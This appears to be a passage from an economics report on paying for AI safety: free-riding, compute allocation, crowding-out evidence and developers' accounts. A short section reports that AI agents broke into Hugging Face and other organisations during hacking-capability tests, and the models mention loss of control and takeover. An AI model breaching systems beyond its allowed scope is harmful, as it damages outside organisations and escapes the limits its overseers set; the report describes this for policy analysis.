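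In *Existential AI risk*, the comment in the same book as Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in preventing extinction. But Jones does not say who would pay. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction also protects every other country, so what Americans paid to avoid Covid-19 may be a poor guide to what they would pay for AI safety.

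Chevalier compares AI with asteroid defence, which also protects other countries. If American spending of $3 billion halved the risk that an asteroid devastates the United States, Chevalier estimates that it lowered each American's chance of dying over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that would save about 4,000 expected lives. The cost would be about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

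The calculation is rough, and Chevalier calls the halving of the risk a guess. Low spending on asteroids also does not prove that low spending is right. Voters may struggle to judge very small risks, and Chevalier expects them to struggle more with AI because experts disagree about the probability of disaster. But the example shows that governments can spend far less than a planner would recommend, even when a technology works and most of the public supports it.

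### Adding free-riding to Jones's model

Jones's planner counts the benefit of safety to everyone and makes everyone pay, so nobody can free-ride. Removing the planner can have a large effect. The table shows this for a world of identical countries, each of which chooses its own spending and counts only the benefit to its own people. It uses Jones's baseline and original formula, without the correction for ten years of costs.

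| Number of countries deciding separately | Safety spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1 (Jones's planner) | 15.8% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0% |

With five countries, each receives only a fifth of the benefit of its own spending, so even the first dollar is no longer worth spending. The countries' efforts are also strategic substitutes, because each dollar removes a fraction of the removable risk the others have left. With two countries, if one spends an extra 1 percent of GDP, the other's best response is to cut its own spending by about 0.6 percent of GDP.

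A private developer would have even less reason to spend, since its owners and staff are a tiny part of the population at risk. Jones's percentage is therefore an estimate of what would be best for everyone together, not a prediction of what any government or company would choose.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Jones leaves open who should give something up for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers one AI developer that divides its computing power among capability research (making more powerful models), safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants more computing power for safety and has to take it from capability research or from customers.

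The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At the start, capability research uses 50 percent of the computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The total doubles every six months. The monthly chance of a catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI, is

(h + k·v)e^(−S).

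The danger of having a model at the current level of capability is h, and the extra danger from each step towards a more capable one is k. The speed of progress is v, and the stock of safety knowledge is S. Slower research leaves the danger h in place for longer, but it gives safety researchers more time to build up S before the most capable models arrive.

Moving computing power from customers to safety resembles an output levy collected in computing power and reserved by law for safety. In the simplest version of the rule, the customers' share of computing power falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. This is equivalent to a 22 percent levy on the computing power the developer would have used to serve customers. Customers lose only 11.5 percent of the value of the service, because the model assumes they give up their least valuable uses first.

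Gan does not make this comparison, and a levy in money would work differently, because a developer could pay it by cutting research, or even safety work, without reducing the computing power available to its customers. Gan's model also has no prices or profits, so we cannot use it to tell whether a developer could afford the levy.

Taking computing power from research leaves customers with the same share but delays better models. Moving one percentage point from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also reduces the total danger by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers would, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Research is therefore the better source if the delay makes customers lose less than 25 percent more in services than they would lose from a direct cut to their share.

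How much customers lose when computing power is taken from capability research depends on what happens after the takeoff period, when the developer no longer needs computing power for that research. If it can use all of the research chips to serve customers, their share of computing power jumps to 95 percent. Customers then lose a lot from any delay, and they lose 68 percent more when a percentage point of computing power is taken from research than when it is taken from them directly. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent, and they lose 6 percent less when the point is taken from research. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent. Computing power should come from customers first if their final share is above this threshold, and from research first if it is below.

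### How much the danger falls

Gan starts from a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if development continues at full speed. Devoting 14.8 percent of computing power to safety throughout lowers the chance to 57.7 percent. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51 percent, for the same total loss of service to customers. In that case, the developer begins with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and customers lose less service at the beginning, when models are weaker and total computing power is smaller.

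If the full-speed chance is 25 percent, the same rule lowers it to 14 percent. Gan adjusts the model so that the rule removes about half of the cumulative danger in both cases, so the second result does not independently support the first. The best rule that also takes computing power from research does less than one percentage point better in either case.

These are all scenario values, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The 75 percent figure and the 18-month period come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, or from 25 to 10 percent in the lower case. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. The model can be used to compare ways of paying for that research, but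 not as evidence that the research would succeed.

### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent threshold changes considerably when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, instead of 50% | 116.0% |
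| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |

A developer that already devotes most of its computing power to research can give up a percentage point with little delay, so research becomes a better source. Research is also a better source when safety researchers learn mostly by studying existing models, because they then benefit less from extra chips and more from extra time. Low productivity makes research a worse source, because additional time brings little safety knowledge while society spends longer exposed to dangerous models.

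A larger programme also favours taking computing power from research, because each further cut hurts customers more once they have given up their least valuable uses. When customers may lose more than about 30 percent of services, taking computing power from research does less harm, even if customers could use every chip that research frees at the end of the takeoff period. A threshold above 100 percent means the same thing, because customers can never receive more than all of the computing power.

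The value that customers put on extra service matters even more than the items in the table. Gan's baseline assumes that quadrupling the service doubles its value. If quadrupling it raises the value by only 41 percent, the threshold is 240 percent. Gan cites evidence that a 1 percent rise in token prices reduces demand by slightly more than 1 percent. In this model, that would mean the value of extra service falls off very quickly and research should pay. But the evidence covers short-run behaviour, and customers may respond more strongly to prices over several years.

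In Gan's baseline, capability research is the cheaper source of extra safety computing whenever its share of computing power exceeds 64 percent. According to the accounts of one developer, Anthropic, at least 73 percent of its computing expenses in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a developer with these accounts should take extra safety computing from capability research.

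The accounts are not enough to answer this question. The 73 percent includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent. It also measures money rather than chips. The equivalent figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, so it could be on either side of 64 percent, and estimates for OpenAI fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. In the model, these shares stay fixed until the regulator acts, but in practice they can cross 64 percent within a year.

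A regulator might also have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities and finds that this uncertainty matters little if safety work does not make models more capable. The chosen rule then comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable rule for a regulator who knows how well the research works. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the baseline budget, even when customers can use all the freed chips. This is because such work brings better models sooner, so a regulator who knew this could have required more of it with no greater loss to customers.

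### What competition could change

Neither model shows how one developer responds to another's safety spending, and Jones's model has no developers. In the interview with Gilson, Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, with each company expecting the race to continue even if that company slows down. The model doesn't include this race. In slides presented in August 2025, Jones lists it as an open question, along with whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

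Gan's model has one developer and represents competition only as a 12-month limit on how long any advance can be delayed. The rules in Gan's main results delay progress by at most 5.5 months, so the limit never affects them. The developer has no aims of its own. The regulator can see how the developer divides its computing power and can set that division directly, so neither free-riding nor crowding out can occur in the model.

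If the developer had a real competitor, taking computing power from customers could move sales, and some of the danger, to the competitor's models, as in the earlier example where only one of two developers paid a levy. Applying the rule to both developers would avoid this.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that competitors become more cautious when one firm credibly slows down, which would make taking computing power from research more attractive than Gan's calculation suggests. But a competitor that was close behind might instead try to overtake, and the harm to the developer would then be far greater than a few months' delay.

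The benefit could also exceed Gan's estimate if the developer published its safety findings and competitors used them, but competitors might then cut their own research.

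## Experiments and field studies on whether public money displaces private

Economists have measured crowding out in laboratory experiments with students and in the accounts of charities. No study appears to have measured it for AI safety, so the estimates below come from people and organisations that differ from AI developers in important ways.

### A compulsory contribution in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, designed a game in which the neutrality theorem predicts 100 percent crowding out. The 108 participants, all from undergraduate economics courses, played in anonymous groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, every player had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. A table showed players how many cents each combination of choices would earn.

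The players' contributions were strategic substitutes. A player whose two partners contributed a total of four tokens earned the most by contributing four, but if the partners contributed eight, the player earned the most by contributing two. Nobody could gain by changing only their own contribution when each player contributed three tokens and earned 61 cents, and this was the only such outcome. If all three contributed six, each would earn 109 cents, but any one of them could then earn 210 cents by contributing nothing.

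In some groups, each player also paid a two-token tax into the fund. In theory, these players should have cut their voluntary contributions from three tokens to one, leaving the total the same. Untaxed players contributed an average of 2.78 tokens, and taxed players contributed 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5 percent.

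Part of the gap between this figure and 100 percent arises because taxed players could not contribute fewer than two tokens. Untaxed players contributed zero or one token in 16 percent of their choices. If they had contributed two tokens in those choices, the untaxed average would have been 3.03, so the minimum could explain almost half of the difference between the groups. It cannot explain all of it, because taxed players also contributed four or more tokens more often, in 39 percent of their choices compared with 26 percent for untaxed players.

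Confusion is not a good explanation either. Andreoni gave 72 of the participants two questions about the best response, and 87.5 percent answered both correctly. But players behaved more as the theory predicts when they would not play together again. They changed partners every four rounds, and crowding out rose to 84 percent in the last round with each set of partners.

*An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Laboratory estimates range from zero to 100 percent, although most are below 100. The 71.5 percent figure is therefore one result from a wide range, even though the game is simple and its payoffs are known.

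### Whether people notice the tax

How experimenters describe a contribution can matter as much as its size. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) asked each participant to divide $20 between themselves and a charity of their choice. Some started with $18 for themselves and $2 for the charity, others with $15 and $5, and all could then give the charity more. Someone who wanted the charity to receive $7 in total would add $5 in the first case and $2 in the second.

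When the experimenters announced the starting amounts without explaining them, crowding out was close to zero. Participants gave about as much of their own money whether the charity already had $2 or $5. When the experimenters instead said that they had taxed the participant's $20 and given the proceeds to the charity, crowding out was nearly 100 percent, even though the possible payoffs were the same.

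Crowding out may be incomplete because people do not fully count the taxes they pay as their own contribution. Leombroni and Szabo credit this explanation, called "fiscal illusion", to Eckel and colleagues. An AI developer would be unlikely to overlook an output levy, because the levy would appear in its accounts, but it might take little notice of a safety programme funded from general taxation. A levy could therefore displace more private spending than general taxation would, even if both funded the same programme.

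Evidence is mixed on whether telling people about a tax changes how much they contribute. Mentioning a tax made a large difference in a single decision about charity, but telling players about it made no difference in Andreoni's repeated game about money. In his main experiment, he hid the tax by removing contributions below two tokens from the table. He told another group that each player had to contribute at least two, and both groups averaged 3.35 tokens.

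### Why people displace less than the theorem predicts

The neutrality theorem assumes that contributors care only about the total amount of the public good, but they may also enjoy contributing, which economists call a "warm glow". In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman fixed in advance the total that a charity would receive. For each dollar a participant gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less. Participants still gave away 20 percent of their money on average.

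A warm glow reduces crowding out because government spending does not replace the satisfaction of one's own gift. Take the earlier example of two developers that each have $100 million to divide between safety and other uses. Suppose each maximizes

ln(x) + ln(G) + w·ln(g)

where x is the money it keeps for other uses, G is total safety spending, g is its own safety spending and w is the strength of the warm glow. If w is 0, the developer cares only about total safety, as before. If w is 0.5, each developer spends $50 million on safety instead of $33.3 million. The table shows how much private spending $20 million of public safety spending then displaces.

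| | Developers pay the tax equally | Outside taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No warm glow (w = 0) | 100% | 67% |
| Warm glow (w = 0.5) | 72% | 23% |

The 72 percent is close to Andreoni's result, but only by coincidence, given the numbers chosen. The difference between the columns matters more, because it shows that preferences that lead to high crowding out when contributors pay the tax can lead to low crowding out when other people pay it. The players in Andreoni's game paid the whole tax themselves, so his estimate is a better guide to a levy on developers than to a safety institute funded by the general public.

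A company can gain from its own safety spending in ways that public spending does not replace, even though it does not feel a warm glow. Its reputation may improve, or it may more easily recruit researchers who care about safety. Like the gains from reliability discussed earlier, these benefits reduce crowding out only if they have diminishing returns.

Andreoni also suggests that a compulsory contribution makes people less afraid of being exploited. Each taxed player knew that both partners would contribute at least two tokens, so a generous player had less to lose. If developers hold back on safety spending because they expect competitors to do nothing, a required minimum for everyone could reassure them in a similar way. Government spending alone would not, because it places no obligation on competitors.

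The mere expectation of public money can also displace private money. Hall's *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* compared two games in which a group had to reach a funding target. In the first, if the group missed the target, the players got their money back and the public good was lost. In the second, if the group missed the target, the government provided the good and taxed everyone to cover the cost. Players contributed less when they had this backstop. Hall argues that this effect comes on top of ordinary crowding out. An AI developer that expects the government to fund any neglected area of safety research has a similar reason not to fund it.

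### Government grants to charities

Field studies have usually found less crowding out than laboratory experiments. Andreoni cites earlier estimates that put crowding out at 5, 13 and 28 percent for charitable giving in the United States. One reason may be that much of the money for a government grant comes from taxpayers who do not donate to the charity that receives it. Another is that simple comparisons can hide crowding out. After a hurricane, for example, a relief charity is likely to receive more money from both the government and private donors, although neither caused the other to give.

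Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in social services, housing, food and employment. A simple comparison suggested that donations rose by 2.5 cents for every extra dollar of grants. They then looked only at changes in grants predicted by the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect federal money without directly affecting donors. On this measure, each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

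Donations could have fallen because donors thought the charity needed less help, or because the charity asked less often. To separate these explanations, Andreoni and Payne estimated that an extra dollar of grants led charities to cut fundraising by 14 cents, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in $5.64. Reduced fundraising would therefore lower donations by about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole fall. The donors' own reaction was an increase of 4 cents, too small to distinguish from zero.

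Charities had reasons to cut back on fundraising even though it was so profitable. Managers may see it as a necessary evil that takes money from their real work, and organisations that rate charities mark them down for high fundraising costs. Donors may not have known about the grants, or may have taken them as a sign that the charity was well run. Payne had earlier found that government grants to academic research institutions increased private donations, which fits this last explanation.

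The total of 76 cents is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. Congressional seniority was also a fairly weak predictor of grants, with an F-statistic of 7.1, when economists often look for at least 10. Grants tended to be smaller where representation was more senior, the opposite of what one might expect. Three statistical methods gave nearly the same estimate, but they all relied on the same predictors.

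Andreoni and Payne's finding that reduced fundraising accounts for most of the fall in donations was more robust than their estimate of the total fall. When they left out one type of charity at a time, the estimated fall ranged from 55 to 77 cents per dollar of public money. It reached $1.26 when they added environmental charities. Reduced fundraising accounted for at least 72 percent of the fall in every version.

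This matters for policy because a government can set conditions for a charity but cannot tell its donors what to give. By these estimates, a charity required to maintain its fundraising would keep its private donations as well as the grant. Without that requirement, a $1,000 grant increased the money available for services by only about $385, including what the charity saved on fundraising.

Donation-funded nonprofits that research AI safety are the closest match to these charities. A developer has no donors, but the head of its safety team still has to argue for a share of the budget. If a government offers to pay for some of the work, the team may find that argument harder to win, or may not try. A grant could require the developer to maintain its own safety budget, but the government would again need a way to stop the developer from relabelling product work as safety.

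Private money can also displace public money. Leombroni and Szabo asked participants in a survey experiment to choose taxes and donations to help poor households. Government spending was lower when donations were possible, but the donations more than made up the difference. If governments respond to AI developers the same way, more private safety spending would somewhat reduce public budgets but still raise total spending.

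### Grants to companies

Charities must spend their money on their mission, but a company can keep as profit whatever a grant saves it on research. The effect of a grant to a company therefore depends on what the company would have done without it.

Suppose a safety research project costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to a developer. The developer would pay for it anyway, so a $4 million grant replaces $4 million of the developer's own money, and crowding out is 100 percent. If the project is worth only $7 million to the developer, the developer would not fund it alone. With the same grant, it would pay the remaining $6 million, so each dollar of public money would bring in $1.50 of private money, which economists call crowding in.

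A government that wants crowding in would have to choose projects that are valuable to the public but not quite profitable for the developer. Developers have an incentive to describe their projects that way, even the ones they already plan to carry out. Comparing companies that receive grants with those that do not has the same weakness as the simple comparison for charities, because a company that is already expanding its research may be more likely to apply for and win a grant.

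The gain in research may also be smaller than the budget suggests if the company has to move specialists from other safety work. In the example, the developer adds $6 million to its safety budget, but if half of the project's researchers come from another safety team and nobody replaces them, research will grow much less than spending. A study that measured only spending would miss this.

### Experiments on AI races

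The charity studies and token games do not involve a race. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, caution by one firm encourages caution by others, and one recent experiment found such behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play competing technology companies. They analysed 338 participants, who played in pairs.

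In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The player who was ahead when the race ended won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their points. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

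In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. Yet participants chose unsafe about equally often in the two riskier versions, contrary to the hypothesis Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

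Participants responded to their opponent's behaviour. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would switch to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The immediate payoffs do not explain this, because unsafe play earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the opponent did. Participants may have feared losing the prize or wanted to retaliate.

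This resembles strategic complements. If developers behave the same way, public money that makes one of them safer could lead its competitors to take more care, instead of leaving the work to others. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern in an exploratory analysis after their registered hypotheses failed, and they warn against reading it as proof that one player's choice caused the other's. The game also could not reveal free-riding on precautions against a shared disaster, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

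Efforts were also complements in Harrison and Hirshleifer's weakest-link games, described earlier, which did include a public good. Andreoni mentions another experiment in which one player's generous contributions encouraged the others to give. How people respond to each other's efforts therefore depends strongly on the rules of the game.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended mostly on what the opponent had just done, as people's did, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on who was ahead.

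Such models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is older and smaller than the seven models in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models may do better, but an average close to the human average would not show that a model responds to the incentives as people do.

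None of these races includes public spending on safety. Two earlier studies with AI players, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), add regulators and users. In the second, the regulator chooses whether to trust developers or verify their systems, and developers choose whether to move quickly or cautiously. Neither side chooses a safety budget, so studies like this cannot measure how much one budget displaces another.

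### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The small groups in the laboratory match a market with a few leading developers reasonably well, but the stakes are much lower. Andreoni's participants earned an average of $13.36, and a generous choice cost them a few cents. A developer that spends $100 million more than its best response has to explain this to investors, and its finance staff can calculate the difference. Developers may therefore respond to incentives more closely in line with the theory than students do.

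Crowding out may still fall well short of 100 percent. The theory predicts less of it when outside taxpayers pay, when costs rise with effort or when the government funds work that developers do not do. Managers also have some freedom to follow their own convictions, and a company's founders may value safety for reasons other than profit. The laboratory results give reason to expect displacement when public and private spending buy the same thing, but they do not show how large it would be for AI.

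Another difference is that Andreoni told the players after every round how much their partners had contributed, whereas developers can keep their safety budgets secret. A developer cannot respond to a change it does not see, so secrecy should reduce crowding out between developers. It does less to reduce crowding out by a government institute that tests a developer's own model, because the developer has to provide access and may receive the results. The donors in Andreoni and Payne's study are a poor guide to that case because they may not have known about the grants.

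A charity can cut its fundraising within a year, but a developer may need longer to shrink or rebuild a specialist team. A study that measured private spending soon after a public programme began could therefore miss most of the displacement. Displacement at a developer can also do more harm than at a charity if the developer spends its savings on faster development, as in the earlier race example.

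A natural experiment could tell us more than another token game about whether public spending on AI safety displaces private spending. If a government institute began testing for one kind of risk before another, researchers could compare how developers' own spending on the two changed. They could also compare developers whose models the institute had tested with those whose models it had not yet tested. Both comparisons would require developers to report safety spending by type of work, using the same definitions before and after testing began.

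## What developers and governments spend, and what levy they could bear

AI developers do not yet keep accounts that separate safety from the rest of their work. Anthropic has come closest to publishing a figure, estimating in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for research went to safety. Gan notes that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not set a separate budget for each kind of work.

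*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that computing power for training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, it came to about $360 million, or 4 percent of Anthropic's total computing bill and 2 percent of its revenue. This estimate is rough, because the week may not have been typical and some internal use is not research. It also leaves out salaries, security and the filters that screen customers' requests.

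Changing the definition of safety could easily move the share by more than any change in what the company does. Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful. If that training used a tenth of research computing and Anthropic counted none of it as safety, adding it would raise the share from 6 to 16 percent. Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer could get much closer to that target by relabelling existing work.

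Other measures are weaker still. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated the share of safety work among developers' publications, using 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found a declining trend for Anthropic. Finke concedes that the method's biggest fault is treating every publication as the same amount of work, when a short post and a long paper may differ enormously in cost. Surveys are limited by what companies will disclose. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) told companies not to share confidential information because the institute planned to publish their answers in full, so few companies would include a detailed budget.

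Companies also describe their safety work differently to different readers. A developer has reason to stress that work in a safety report and to play down its cost in a document for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale understates both the danger and what the company would pay to avoid it.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

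OpenAI made the best-known commitment to a safety budget. In July 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received the promised share.

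Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it covered would have been a smaller share of the company's total each year, because the 20 percent applied to what OpenAI had in mid-2023 and it has bought far more since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) puts OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, based on press reports, about three times the 2024 figure. If a developer's computing power triples every year, a fifth of today's stock will be about 7 percent of the total in one year and 2 percent in two. A share of each year's computing power would keep pace with growth, though someone outside the company would still have to check what it was used for.

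### What governments spend

The most familiar figures for public bodies are the ones governments announced when they set the bodies up. The British government gave £100 million in April 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year for the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission planned in May 2024 to employ more than 140 people at its AI Office.

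These figures are old and can't be meaningfully added together. The British figure was start-up money with no fixed period, the American one was a limit for a single year, and the European one is a number of people. The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI in Europe, so only part of its staff's time is safety work in the sense used here. An institute's budget also leaves out contributions in kind, such as free access to a developer's model and help from the developer's engineers with the tests.

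A worldwide total for safety spending would therefore mix money, staff and computing power from different years, count some work twice and omit other work. It is safer to ask what one party spends on one kind of work.

The data are poor, but crowding out has an upper limit because public spending cannot displace more private spending than there is. A levy of 10 percent on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $1.6 billion. If Anthropic had responded by ending all $360 million of its spending on safety computing, its crowding out would have been 22 percent of the money raised. Including safety salaries would raise the figure, but they would have to be several times the computing cost to bring it near 100 percent.

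### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. If safety efforts are strategic substitutes, one party should do less when the other does more, so we might look for substitution in what each party did next.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and later said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

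The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, to have independent auditors assess their controls, and to give a board committee oversight. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, does not set aside any computing power for safety research.

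So everyone seems to have done more at about the same time, although a two-week pause can't be added to an evaluator's salary to get a total. This isn't evidence against substitution, because the break-in changed how much safety each party wanted regardless of what the others did.

Take two developers that each spent $100 million on safety before an incident and $150 million after it. Their efforts could be substitutes, with each developer's best response equal to

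A − 0.5 × the other's spending,

where A is what it would spend if the other spent nothing. An incident that raised A from $150 million to $225 million would produce these figures. But their efforts could also be complements, with a best response of

A + 0.5 × the other's spending.

An incident that raised A from $50 million to $75 million would then produce the same figures, so even exact data on the two budgets would not show which case had occurred.

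A change that affected only one developer could show whether the developers' safety spending levels are strategic substitutes or complements. If a court had ordered the first developer alone to raise its spending to $150 million, with no incident, the second would have cut its own to $75 million if they were substitutes and raised it to $125 million if they were complements. The break-in, however, affected every developer. They all learned something new from it about what AI agents can do, and it worried their customers and regulators. Anthropic also had its own breaches to deal with, so its pause may have had little to do with OpenAI.

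The companies' statements about each other are a little more informative. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. That describes strategic complements, but the statement is addressed to investors and concerns speed rather than safety spending. Anthropic also gives up nothing by offering restraint that depends on everyone else.

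### When safety work removes the warning signs

The aftermath of the break-in also prompted an argument for substitution that does not depend on free-riding. Companies and governments spend more on safety after visible accidents. Work that prevents such accidents also removes the reason for that spending, so a charity that funds the work may replace money others would have spent a little later. Keeping budgets secret would not prevent this, because companies respond to how often things go wrong and don't need to know that the charity exists.

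How much outside funding crowds out companies' own safety work depends on how strongly companies react to incidents. Suppose that AI needs 100 units of safety work, that each missing unit causes one visible incident a year, and that companies do four units of work for each incident. Without outside help, they settle at 80 units of work and 20 incidents. If charities contribute 10 units, companies cut their own work to 72 units and the total rises only to 82, so 80 percent of the contribution is crowded out. If companies do only one unit of work per incident, half of the contribution is crowded out. Crowding out would be complete only if a tiny rise in incidents led to an enormous rise in company spending.

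Some outside work doesn't lead companies to reduce their own safety effort. Research into controlling much more capable systems, or into how countries could verify a treaty, may prevent few of today's accidents. Making incidents easier to notice and understand could even raise private effort. In the example, if better investigations led companies to do nine units of work per incident instead of four, they would do 90 units without anyone else preventing an accident. Political campaigning can turn a warning into law, though AI companies may respond by spending more on lobbying.

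The argument is dangerous because someone who took it too far might welcome accidents, and an accident that persuades governments to act may first hurt many people. It is also unclear whether preventing small accidents makes things worse in the long run. Small accidents might prompt work that prevents larger and more persuasive ones, in which case avoiding the small ones only changes the timing.

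The loss also depends on who does the safety work. A company that reacts to bad publicity may fix whatever caused the publicity and leave the underlying fault in place. Outside researchers trying to fix that fault would be doing work the company would not have done, and the 80 percent in the example would overstate the loss. The argument applies only while failures are survivable. If AI systems became capable of taking over, the first sign of too little safety work might be a takeover.

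The events of 2026 fit the first half of the argument, since developers did act after an accident. They would plausibly have done less if someone had prevented the accident, but this is a guess. The amount of effort that prevention displaces also depends on how long the reaction would have lasted. It is a year of extra effort if companies would have returned to their old habits within a year, and much more if they would have set up permanent teams.

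### What Anthropic's accounts show

Under the margin rule from the earlier theory, the highest levy a developer can pay without changing its prices or sales is its profit margin. Until recently, outsiders had to guess at developers' margins, but Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company would be the first stand-alone frontier AI developer to sell shares to the public.

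Anthropic's operating result, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business, is a better guide to what levy it could bear than its net loss. In the first half of 2026, it reported an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is almost useless for this purpose because $72.4 billion of it came mostly from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no money left the company.

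Anthropic's operating result improved quickly within the half-year, from an implied loss of about $1.7 billion between January and March to its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. For 2025, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion and revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

Figures for the third quarter of 2026 come only from press reports, not from the prospectus. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion, and thezvi cites Bloomberg for an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of half-year or quarterly results, so all the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

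The table applies the margin rule to each period. In the last column, customers pay half of the levy through higher prices and buy as much as before.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Margin | Highest levy, no pass-through | Highest levy, half passed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all operating costs | $4.6 billion | −175% | none | none |
| First half of 2026, all operating costs | $16.3 billion | −4% | none | none |
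| Second quarter of 2026, all operating costs | $11.6 billion | almost 9% | almost 9% | about 16% |
| Third quarter of 2026, adjusted costs | $16.8 billion | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| First half of 2026, before research and general overheads | $16.3 billion | 66% | 66% | 80% |

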